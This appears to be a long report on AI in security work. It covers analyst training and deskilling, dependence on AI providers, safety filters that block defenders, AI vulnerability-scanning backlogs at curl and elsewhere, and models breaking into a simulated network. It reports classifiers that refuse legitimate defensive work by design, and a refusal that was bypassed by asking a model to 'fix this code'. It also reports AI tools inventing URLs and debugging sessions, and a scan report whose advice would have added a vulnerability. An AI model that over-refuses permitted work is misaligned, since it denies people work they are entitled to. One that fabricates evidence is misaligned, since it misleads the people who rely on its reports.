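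In ISC2's survey of 856 security professionals who use AI, 63 percent said they now spend more time reviewing its output. But these people already have jobs, and it is doubtful that a newcomer could do the same work. Cicero says expertise takes thousands of hours of practice, which a new graduate has not had.

The Florida researchers' results suggest which parts of the Companion's output a beginner could check. Analysts hardly used the Companion until it began to attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them confirm a claim at a glance. A beginner could do the same, but the verdicts were harder to check. In seven tickets, the Companion concluded that the activity was malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers found that the Companion had clearly erred in only one of these. The other six were judgment calls, mostly about how much weight to give a clean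 reputation against a suspicious pattern. Cicero's pairs might work here, because a senior colleague could explain the call, but they take up the senior staff time that employers are trying to save.

Simulated training would let people learn without working the alert queue at all. Hahn and colleagues built a "Mock-SOC" in which 25 university students investigated two staged attacks, a data breach with forged login credentials and a ransomware attack on a web shop. The students had no SOC software and no playbook, the step-by-step instructions junior analysts normally follow. They had to request each piece of evidence and, in the first scenario, explain to a researcher why they wanted it.

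Simulated sessions may teach reasoning better than a real alert queue does. According to the researchers, working from playbooks leaves little room for reasoning, and analysts who never get past them tend to stagnate, burn out and leave. The trainees enjoyed the sessions and thought they would help their careers, but that is far from showing that the sessions can replace a year of triage. The researchers had picked the trainees from more than 60 applicants, partly for their experience, and had trimmed the data to at most five fields of each type, whereas real logs are full of irrelevant detail. Nobody has yet compared the trainees' later work with that of analysts who learned on the job. It is also unclear who would pay for the simulations, since an employer who won't train beginners on real alerts has little reason to train them on simulated ones.

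Junior analysts could also learn from AI tools. In SANS's report, Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft says the real risk is using AI to automate "growth pathways" instead of accelerating them. The Companion, for example, displays every step and result of an investigation, so a beginner could read a hundred worked examples in a week. But the analysts in the trial asked it for an explanation on only one of 108 tickets. They were experienced and had less need to ask, though a beginner with a full queue may not ask much either.

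Research on AI as a tutor is limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single undergraduate who was new to competitive hacking and surveyed 29 people who had attempted challenges from an Austrian competition. A study of one student without a comparison group can't show that AI speeds up learning.

Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, used far more data, from six years of security competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University. Newcomers in 2026 did better than those of any earlier year. But students who returned to compete after AI tools had become widespread improved at nearly half the rate of those who had returned earlier, even after the researchers accounted for how long each had used the platform. They conclude that students can now get the right answer without building the skill.

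This suspicion is reasonable, but the data also fit other explanations. Students who start at a higher level have less room to improve. And if AI is supplying the answers, the newcomers' high scores don't prove they were better prepared either. In 2026 the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes, which looks more like outside help than talent. Finding out what the students understand would require testing them without AI.

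### Do experienced people lose their skills?

A separate claim is that AI harms even the people who keep their jobs, because they stop practising their skills. A company could hire as many juniors as ever and still have this problem. In *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, Goldfarb (November 2026) warned that relying too much on AI could erode creativity, clear communication and critical thinking, which teams need most when there is no playbook. In *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, Kjoelen (2026) accepted that AI makes teams more efficient but urged leaders to balance it with hands-on training. In *Is AI dulling skills — or creating smarter cybersecurity professionals?*, Livingston (2026) asked experts whether newcomers will develop the necessary instincts or new kinds of expertise.

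Security professionals in this debate tend to confuse never learning a skill with losing one. Vaughn, in *Automating Ourselves Into a Cybersecurity Crisis*, imagines an attack in 2040 that the AI doesn't detect, while analysts wait for its recommendation because "they’ve never learned how to investigate without it". A veteran who has let an assistant do the lookups for five years might have lost that skill, but could probably relearn it faster than Vaughn's analysts could learn it for the first time.

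The best evidence of actual skill loss comes from outside security. According to research on generative AI and critical thinking described in Just Security, handing over low-stakes tasks seems harmless but leaves people out of practice when the stakes are high. A SOC closely fits this pattern, since nearly all alerts are harmless and analysts are there to catch the rare real one. Just Security also cites a study suggesting that continuous exposure to AI may "deskill" endoscopists, the doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. In another study, which it calls controversial, people who wrote with AI showed weaker connections between key brain regions than when they wrote alone. None of these studies tested security analysts, and nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in which analysts work with AI for some months and then without it.

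Security professionals surveyed by ISC2 were divided on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace, with 37 percent saying yes and 36 percent saying no. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, reports that most SOC staff find their work more satisfying with AI, including those who say it is holding back their skills. People may therefore not resist losing skills even when they notice it.

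Some of the lost skill may not matter. Knowing which menu contains the device register is a perishable skill in Hahn's sense, and the time saved can go into harder problems. One analyst at the university said the Companion took over "boring procedural tasks so I can analyze better". The analysts also stayed alert. They removed the Companion's recommended action from 34 of the 108 reports, and one analyst asked where a web address had come from and found that the Companion had made it up.

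The analyst who praised the extra time for analysis later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When the system was down for maintenance, he and the two other heavy users asked when it would be back. Their work on those days would have been a useful test of whether they had lost any skill, although four months is probably too short for much loss to show.

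## The view that defenders will depend too much on large AI providers

The analyst who wouldn't work tickets without the Companion depended on a freely available model running on one machine inside his own SOC, so nobody outside the university could switch it off. A team that builds its work around Claude is in a weaker position, because Anthropic can turn down its application, stop its sessions, keep its data and change its prices. These are best treated as four separate problems, since a reply that settles one may not address another.

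### Four kinds of dependence

The most obvious worry is that the provider will refuse or withdraw access. A small penetration-testing firm might set its prices on the assumption that Claude will do half the work. If Anthropic rejects the firm, or approves it and later withdraws access over activity that breaks its policies, the firm still owes its clients the tests. It could also lose access through a clerical mistake, because Anthropic counts every administrator of an API account toward the 75-user limit for Red Team Access. An organization that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but defenders responding to an attack may need access sooner.

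Providers also decide what counts as legitimate security work. Testers used to settle this with the system's owner, usually in a signed contract. Now Anthropic has a say as well, though its filters can't check who owns the code or what the contract allows. Even if everyone at Anthropic means well, the company will tend to block too much, because it would get far more bad publicity if its model helped someone break into a hospital than if the model refused to help the hospital's own staff and delayed their work by a few hours.

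Data retention is another concern. When a firm tests a bank, its prompts amount to a list of ways into the bank. Members agree to let Anthropic keep such material, but in client work much of it belongs to someone else. The exemptions from retention cover only internal use, so a consultancy apparently can't rely on one when it works for clients. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that requiring 30 days of retention for its Fable model "carries real costs for us with customers".

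The last worry is about price. An open-source project that gets free scans from Anthropic may stop maintaining its own scanning tools, and would then have no alternative ready if the company started charging or lost interest. Anthropic has already changed the terms for one model several times. In July 2026, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for one week, after which they were to buy credits. It then extended the offer by five days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. By October, Fable was again part of the allowance on the Max and Ultra plans. These changes are not outrageous, but a volunteer maintainer would find them hard to plan around. The title of RUSI's *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) suggests that some European companies were unhappy about costs by July. Anthropic has also filed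 for a stock market listing, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and shareholders may be less patient with free scans.

### A blocked session in September

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes running into the filters. He writes a German technology blog and sometimes looks for security flaws, which he reports to the systems' owners. On September 26 he was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and by his own account was not attempting anything offensive. A cyber classifier flagged the session, Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer, and the older, weaker Opus 4.8 continued in its place. The same thing had happened a few times while he was tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system.

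He never found out exactly what had set off the filter. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the trigger may have been text that he hadn't typed. He decided to apply to the CVP, which took four steps:

1. He proved his identity with an official photo ID.
2. He filled in a form about his work and why he needed access.
3. He supplied evidence that anyone could check, including his blog and his public profiles.
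4. He waited for Anthropic's safeguards team to review the application and email its decision.

He also had to accept data retention. The approval would apply to his private account and not to his employer's.

According to the title of his post, he got Claude unlocked. In principle, this lifted the default block on dual-use work, but it may not have helped with his original problem. Anthropic says the program covered Opus 5 and some older models before October 6. Opus 5.5, the model that had stopped him, isn't on that list. If the list is complete, he would have had to wait for the October expansion.

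That expansion also changed the terms for freelancers like him. The portal he used in September advertised basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward). Ten days later, Anthropic reserved penetration testing and red teaming for organizations, so a freelancer with the same passport, blog and skills would now get only Defense Access. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the change shows how quickly a provider can restrict legitimate work without giving the people affected a say in the decision.

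Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in a September email that these blocks may be false positives, and offered a form for contesting them.

Van de Meer thinks it is absolutely right that such help isn't open to everyone, and he would have been more worried without a filter.

### How often the filters stop legitimate work

Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

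./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November 19, describes a senior product engineer's frustration with Claude's safeguards. He had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to having to hand over his passport, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention to get permission to protect his own service. Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that the post got more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

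Two of these complaints are a little overstated, given the two-day target for Defense Access and the retention exemptions for internal work. The main complaint is stronger. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems that people own or operate, but as Cornelißen points out, the technology is the obstacle, because a filter can check only whether a request looks like an attack.

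In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which in early tests blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. By Anthropic's account, the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If they are, most of the blocks it eliminated were mistakes or part of the safety margin.

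That is a large improvement for one release, but the figures don't show how often Fable 5.1 blocked people or how many of the remaining blocks are wrong. They also compare two versions of Fable, whereas van de Meer was using Opus 5.5 when he was blocked. The angry post appeared nine days after Pogorelec's article, but its author doesn't name the model he used, so it is unclear whether the old filters or the improved ones blocked him. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing by design.

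### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026, defenders lost access to two Anthropic models because of a US government order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strict filters and went to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

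The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic soon traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had given Fable code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches that pointed to the flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she concluded that the weakness couldn't meaningfully be repaired without making the model worse for defenders, who need this kind of help.

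The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, after almost 19 days. Mythos took longer to reach foreign partners. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been negotiating for access since late May. The trade site Techzine reports that it eventually got Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The ban caused only part of the delay, as the two sides also spent months arguing over the terms.

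Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter against the ban. It had just over 40 signatures on the Sunday after the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 within days. The signers included security chiefs and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos. They argued that the ban took the best models from defenders while attackers kept their own models. Stamos went further in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, saying the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

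The letter's signers wrote that losing Fable was dangerous, but also that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar code reviews. If so, defenders could have switched to one of those for three weeks without losing much. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, complained that the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that lifting the ban would still leave most defenders without Mythos, since only Glasswing members could use it.

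Anthropic's tests support the signers' claim that the ban was unnecessary. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. But the result also suggests that defenders didn't depend heavily on Fable, at least for this kind of work. Defenders had used the model for only three days, which is hardly enough time to reorganize a SOC around it. A ban on a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

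The episode does show that a provider can lose control of access. An approved customer who followed every rule would still have lost Fable that Friday evening, and Anthropic could do nothing except negotiate. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, drew this lesson in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, which said the "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis.

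The ban also changed what Fable would do after its return. Anthropic described the behavior Amazon had found as routine defensive work, but then trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. The company admitted that this classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Defenders regained access under a narrower definition of acceptable work, which the government had helped write.

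### Existing vendors and rival labs

A natural reply is that security teams already depend on outside companies. They store their logs in another company's cloud, rent their detection software, and pay the price the vendor sets at renewal. This reply seems right about price, since a team that has handled a few software renewals can also handle usage credits.

The reply is weaker on data, because a backup company stores a customer's files to give them back, while Anthropic keeps prompts partly to check whether the customer is misusing the model. The reply also barely addresses who decides whether work is legitimate. A log-search tool doesn't normally stop halfway through an investigation because a search resembles an attacker's.

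Teams can also reduce their risk by using more than one provider. Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, joined OpenAI's trusted-access program and Anthropic's CVP in the same month. A firm with access to both can switch if one lab suspends its account or doubles its prices. This is probably the best protection against refusal by a single company, though small firms and freelancers may struggle to pass two vetting processes.

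Adding a second American provider offers less protection against restrictions imposed by the US government. In June, US officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. A utility in Hamburg or Lyon with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would still depend on US government decisions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends that critical services have viable alternatives, but calls full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor a practical goal for Europe.

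### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more complete answer. The engineer whom Claude had blocked used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model hosted in the EU, to help him confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair. He still relied on someone else's servers, but if that host raised its prices or introduced a passport check, he could run the same model on another host's servers. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, observes that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on a user's own machine. Client data can also stay on that machine.

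These models used to be much worse at security work, but the gap has narrowed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. On a test of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent.

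For a blocked defender, the more relevant comparison may be with Opus 4.8, which takes over when the filters stop a newer model. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reports in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, beat Opus 4.8 when both were given only a prompt. On that evidence, a defender whose session falls back to Opus 4.8 might do better to switch to an open model.

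Open models lag behind the best closed ones. Anthropic has released several stronger Mythos models since the Preview, and a defender who needs the newest will have to apply for it or buy a product that includes it. Running a large open model in-house takes hardware and staff, which a volunteer project may not have. Defenders who use open models also depend on Chinese labs to keep publishing them. If the labs stopped, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind.

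### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

Supporters of vetting, including van de Meer, accept that it creates dependence but argue that it is worthwhile because an ID check at least makes criminals take a risk. That is a good reason for a provider to refuse some applicants and monitor those it accepts, but it is irrelevant to the prices a provider charges.

The engineer answers that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use models without safeguards. Cornelißen similarly cites the FBI as finding that attackers prefer such models. But attackers would also turn to those models if the filters worked, because they couldn't get help from Claude. Defenders benefit as long as the models attackers use instead are weaker.

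How much vetting helps depends on how far open models lag behind the vetted ones. If open models catch up after about five months, vetting a particular model is useful for about that long, and afterwards mostly inconveniences honest users. By then there is usually a stronger model to protect, so there can still be a case for vetting the newest models. Strict filters are harder to justify for abilities that attackers can already download.

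It also doesn't justify stopping an engineer who is repairing his own product. Anthropic says that reviewing code and patching known flaws are ordinary work that should need no vetting, so the way to fix blocks like his is to make the filter more accurate, not to process applications faster.

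## The view that automating routine security work is welcome

Some posters in October were glad to see routine work automated, and they may be right even if the worries about junior jobs and large providers are justified. They can argue that much routine security work never gets done, so a tool that does it puts nobody out of a job. They can also argue that AI creates work for people, because someone has to check and fix what it finds. The first argument could be true without the second, since AI could do neglected work for years without creating any jobs.

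### Work that nobody was doing

Suppose a company gets 200 alerts a day and has four analysts. At 45 minutes per alert, the Reddit poster's triage time before AI, each analyst gets through about ten in an eight-hour shift, so nearly 160 alerts a day go unread. The company would need 19 analysts to review them all. If AI cut triage to less than two minutes per alert, as it did for the poster, the four analysts could review all 200 in less than two hours.

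One analyst could also clear it in a single shift, which may lead the company to employ fewer analysts. The argument is stronger for organizations that have no analysts. A dental practice with no security staff, for example, could have an AI tool monitor its computers without replacing anyone. Many small and medium-sized businesses lack dedicated internal risk-management functions, according to guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported by TechInformed.

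Volunteer maintainers have no security staff for automation to replace. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025), the average cloud workload depends on more than 500 outside components, many of them maintained by unpaid volunteers. Maintainers wanted automation before the current models existed. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) identified 37 aspects of managing vulnerabilities and found that the most challenging were mistrust of the software supply chain and a lack of automation. Maintainers have since received a great deal of automation, but most of it finds vulnerabilities, and they had wanted help managing them.

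Companies rarely publish how many alerts their analysts leave unread, but the curl project works in public, so its overload is easier to document. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) that the project was getting three or four security reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and a single report could take from hours to several days. During one stretch in October 2026, about ten new reports came in per day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

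This is an awkward example for people who welcome AI, because AI tools produced much of the flood of reports. But curl can't stop strangers from running those tools on its code. People often advise Stenberg to ignore the reports, and he answers in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave real vulnerabilities open and betray curl's users. Maintainers will get the extra reports whether or not they like AI, so they may as well have AI tools to help.

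### More attacks on old weaknesses

Attackers have automated their routine work too. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use AI hacking frameworks originally built for red teams, and run them on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a successful attack on the European Commission in October.

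The NCSC says these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, but an attacker can now find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Three weeks earlier, NCSC chief Richard Horne had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to officials at the time, vendors were finding far more vulnerabilities but experts hadn't yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two announcements are compatible if attackers mostly use AI to find old mistakes.

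If so, the attacks are a good reason to automate routine defense. The NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That includes replacing old keys, closing forgotten connections and installing patches, chores that a short-staffed team puts off. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but this helps only if a person or an automated system reads the alerts.

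The attacks are a weaker reason to welcome Anthropic's October expansion, because finding a forgotten key doesn't require a Mythos model. They also don't show that defenders can leave the work to machines. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

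### Anthropic's backlog

Some argue that AI creates work for people because it has become much faster at finding flaws, while people haven't become faster at checking the results. According to Anthropic, language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code shows the effect. In six months, its models produced about 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, nearly five times the 6,000 or so that people reviewed. At the reviewers' pace of 1,000 a month, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing new. By November 9, VulnCheck counted nearly 38,000 findings, which would put Anthropic's staff more than two and a half years behind if they have kept to the same pace.

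Companies that scan their own code can run into the same problem. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, most of a working year for one person, and cost about $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. The half-hour figure is an assumption by Contrast, which sells security tools, but even at five minutes per finding the review would cost far more than the scan.

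A backlog of work doesn't mean there are jobs to fill, though. Anthropic could have hired enough reviewers to keep up, but it used OSS Scanner to pass the checking on to maintainers instead. Some maintainers evidently want the raw findings. By the day after the launch, projects had submitted 116 pull requests to the service, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), although not all will be from eligible projects.

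### From invented flaws to real ones

A year or so earlier, few maintainers would have asked for raw AI output. Stenberg's slides describe a typical bad report, in which the faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the AI had made up a debugging session as proof. He writes that saying "This isn't real" many times a day leads to burnout. On February 1, 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws.

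By October, the reports had improved. Stenberg no longer called them slop, because they were "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". But he said that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as reports written by people and sometimes better (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). He particularly liked reports with a working exploit attached, because an engineer can verify them right away. Arapov's praise appeared in coverage of Anthropic's launch, so he may be more satisfied than most.

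Better reports have not reduced the work at curl. A maintainer can dismiss a report of a flaw in a nonexistent function fairly quickly, but an accurate report about an obscure part of the code may take hours or days to assess. On October 9, curl had 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for one release cycle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. Later that month the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. The argument that AI creates human work is therefore correct about curl, but the people doing that work hadn't asked for more.

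### How many wrong reports get through

In *Anthropic is doing the messy part out loud*, the blogger claudenews (2026) quotes Anthropic as putting OSS Scanner's true-positive rate above 90 percent. This agrees with the company's other figures, which imply a rate of about 92 percent if all 5,500 vulnerabilities it had verified by October came from the findings that people reviewed.

If Anthropic sent out all 23,000 unreviewed candidates at 90 percent precision, about 2,300 of the reports would be wrong. A maintainer of the image software ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). At that rate, maintainers would spend 1,150 to 2,300 hours on the wrong reports. Reading the whole set would take ten times as long, or about six to twelve years of full-time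 work for one person.

Anthropic won't send all of them, since OSS Scanner covers only projects that sign up. But curl did sign up, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, has published the results. On November 5, the project received a single email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, with 23 ordinary bugs as an extra. The maintainers reached these verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
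|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 described a real bug, a precision of 91 percent and almost exactly what Anthropic expects. If only reports of real vulnerabilities count as correct, the precision was 11 percent, well below the 44 percent that was still possible based on VulnCheck's partial count.

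The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code in curl with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who followed that advice because the scanner is usually right would have made curl less secure.

The 11 percent can't be assumed to hold for other projects. Many people have already audited curl's code, so few serious flaws probably remain, and the project has recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium. The scanner seems to do better on serious flaws. Penetration testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Duplicates still take up maintainers' time.

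Some of curl's problems are fixable because projects can tell the scanner how to rate severity and which inputs to treat as potentially malicious. Later batches may then fit curl's standards better. Unreviewed reports also have no 90-day deadline after which Anthropic may publish them, so maintainers can set the trivial ones aside. Overall, Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He is glad to get bugs reported, but says it seems reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

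### Fixing as the bottleneck

Anthropic has said that the bottleneck is now in verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*. These are different jobs, and although the experts Todd interviewed in October agreed that finding flaws isn't enough, they didn't all mean that writing patches is the slow part.

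Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said the bottleneck is knowing which vulnerabilities matter and stopping those. He noted that attackers seldom use them. VulnCheck confirmed that 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities, or 1.3 percent, had been exploited, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, objected that nobody should have to wait for an attack before fixing a flaw. But she thinks a flaw in an exposed critical system matters far more than the same flaw in a well-isolated one. On both views, someone who knows the system has to choose what to fix first, and a list of 3,560 findings makes that choice harder.

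Maintainers disagree about which step is slowest. Stenberg writes in his slides that confirmed problems in curl are usually quick to fix, so most of the time goes into assessment. A maintainer of Netty, a widely used networking library, told GitHub and Microsoft that the hard part is fixing problems, which depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time. In May, the newsletter writer robtlee73 put the time to patch a serious flaw at about two weeks and noted that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

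The Netty comment comes from a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried sending fewer and better reports. The companies' account of it is titled *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). A Microsoft model scanned six open-source projects, GitHub's security lab removed duplicates, and seven researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. The companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of these and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

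The table compares this with three other efforts. The security firm Trail of Bits used AI to look for bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Its figures are from August.

| Source of the reports | Findings | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own scanning, reviewed findings | About 6,000 | 217 | Under 4% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
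| OSS Scanner at curl, real bugs only | 41 | 30 | 73% |

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot led to fixes for a far larger share of reported bugs than Anthropic's scanning did, and the human checks and suggested fixes probably helped. But the pilot was tiny, and all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time for repairs than most. Curl fixed an even larger share in 13 days, from reports that nobody had checked beforehand. Its maintainers worked "fiercely", in Stenberg's word, and still had eleven reported bugs left to address. A small project without paid developers could hardly keep up that pace for every new batch of reports.

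### Automated patching and whether the extra work lasts

All of this makes human work look plentiful, but the extra work will be temporary if Anthropic reaches its goal of automating most triage and patching. Companies that pay $315 for a scan and $128,000 for the review will be eager to buy that automation.

The amount of work left for people depends on how much the number of findings grows and how much of the work on each one AI takes over. If findings rise tenfold and AI does 80 percent of the resulting work, people have twice as much to do as before. Their workload stays the same if AI does 90 percent and halves if it does 95 percent.

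The work might also shrink because AI tools are finding bugs that have been in the code for years, and there are only so many of those. Stenberg expects the discoveries to slow down eventually, and new findings already tend to be less serious. Anthropic forecasts that AI will favor defense in two years, partly because developers will catch more bugs before they release their software. Anthropic has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but its forecast seems plausible given how quickly the models improved on CyberGym.

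So far, automated patching saves maintainers some work but doesn't replace them. According to *Claude Security*, Anthropic's page for its code-scanning product, Claude drafts a patch for each validated finding, but a person still has to approve it. OSS Scanner suggested patches for many of the flaws it reported to curl. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

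The Trail of Bits figures are more encouraging. Of the 679 fixes that had reached the projects, maintainers had accepted 466, or 69 percent, and the other 213 were still open. Most of the firm's 2,036 reports had no fix yet, though some of those turned out not to need one. It is unclear how many of the accepted patches AI wrote without help, so the figures don't show how close patching is to full automation.

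Automated patches can also create a backlog, because anyone can now generate one in minutes but a maintainer still has to decide whether it is safe to include. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in code changes written partly with AI. Their quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their AI agent had produced. Curl, which has billions of installations, responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

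If AI learns to make that decision reliably, the argument that it creates work for people will fail, but the argument that it does work that would otherwise be neglected will become stronger. A volunteer maintainer or a dental practice would welcome having AI find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. But a student who starts a three-year degree in 2026 hoping to triage AI findings could see much of that work disappear before graduation if Anthropic's two-year forecast is right.

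## How far security work still needs human judgment

What that student can expect depends on which parts of the job AI can't take over. Most posters in October thought human judgment was one of them, but people use the word for at least four things:

- technical skill: finding a flaw and proving that an attacker could use it
- knowledge of the organization: which systems matter, and what staff may shut down
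- accountability: who answers for a decision
- supervision: making sure that the AI itself stays within its instructions

The posters seem to be on weak ground about technical skill and on firmer ground about the rest.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a demanding test of technical skill on December 1, 2026. It tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. AISI's earlier practice networks contained a weak path for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the best practices of cyber defense. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the network, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

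Two OpenAI models got in every time they finished a run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

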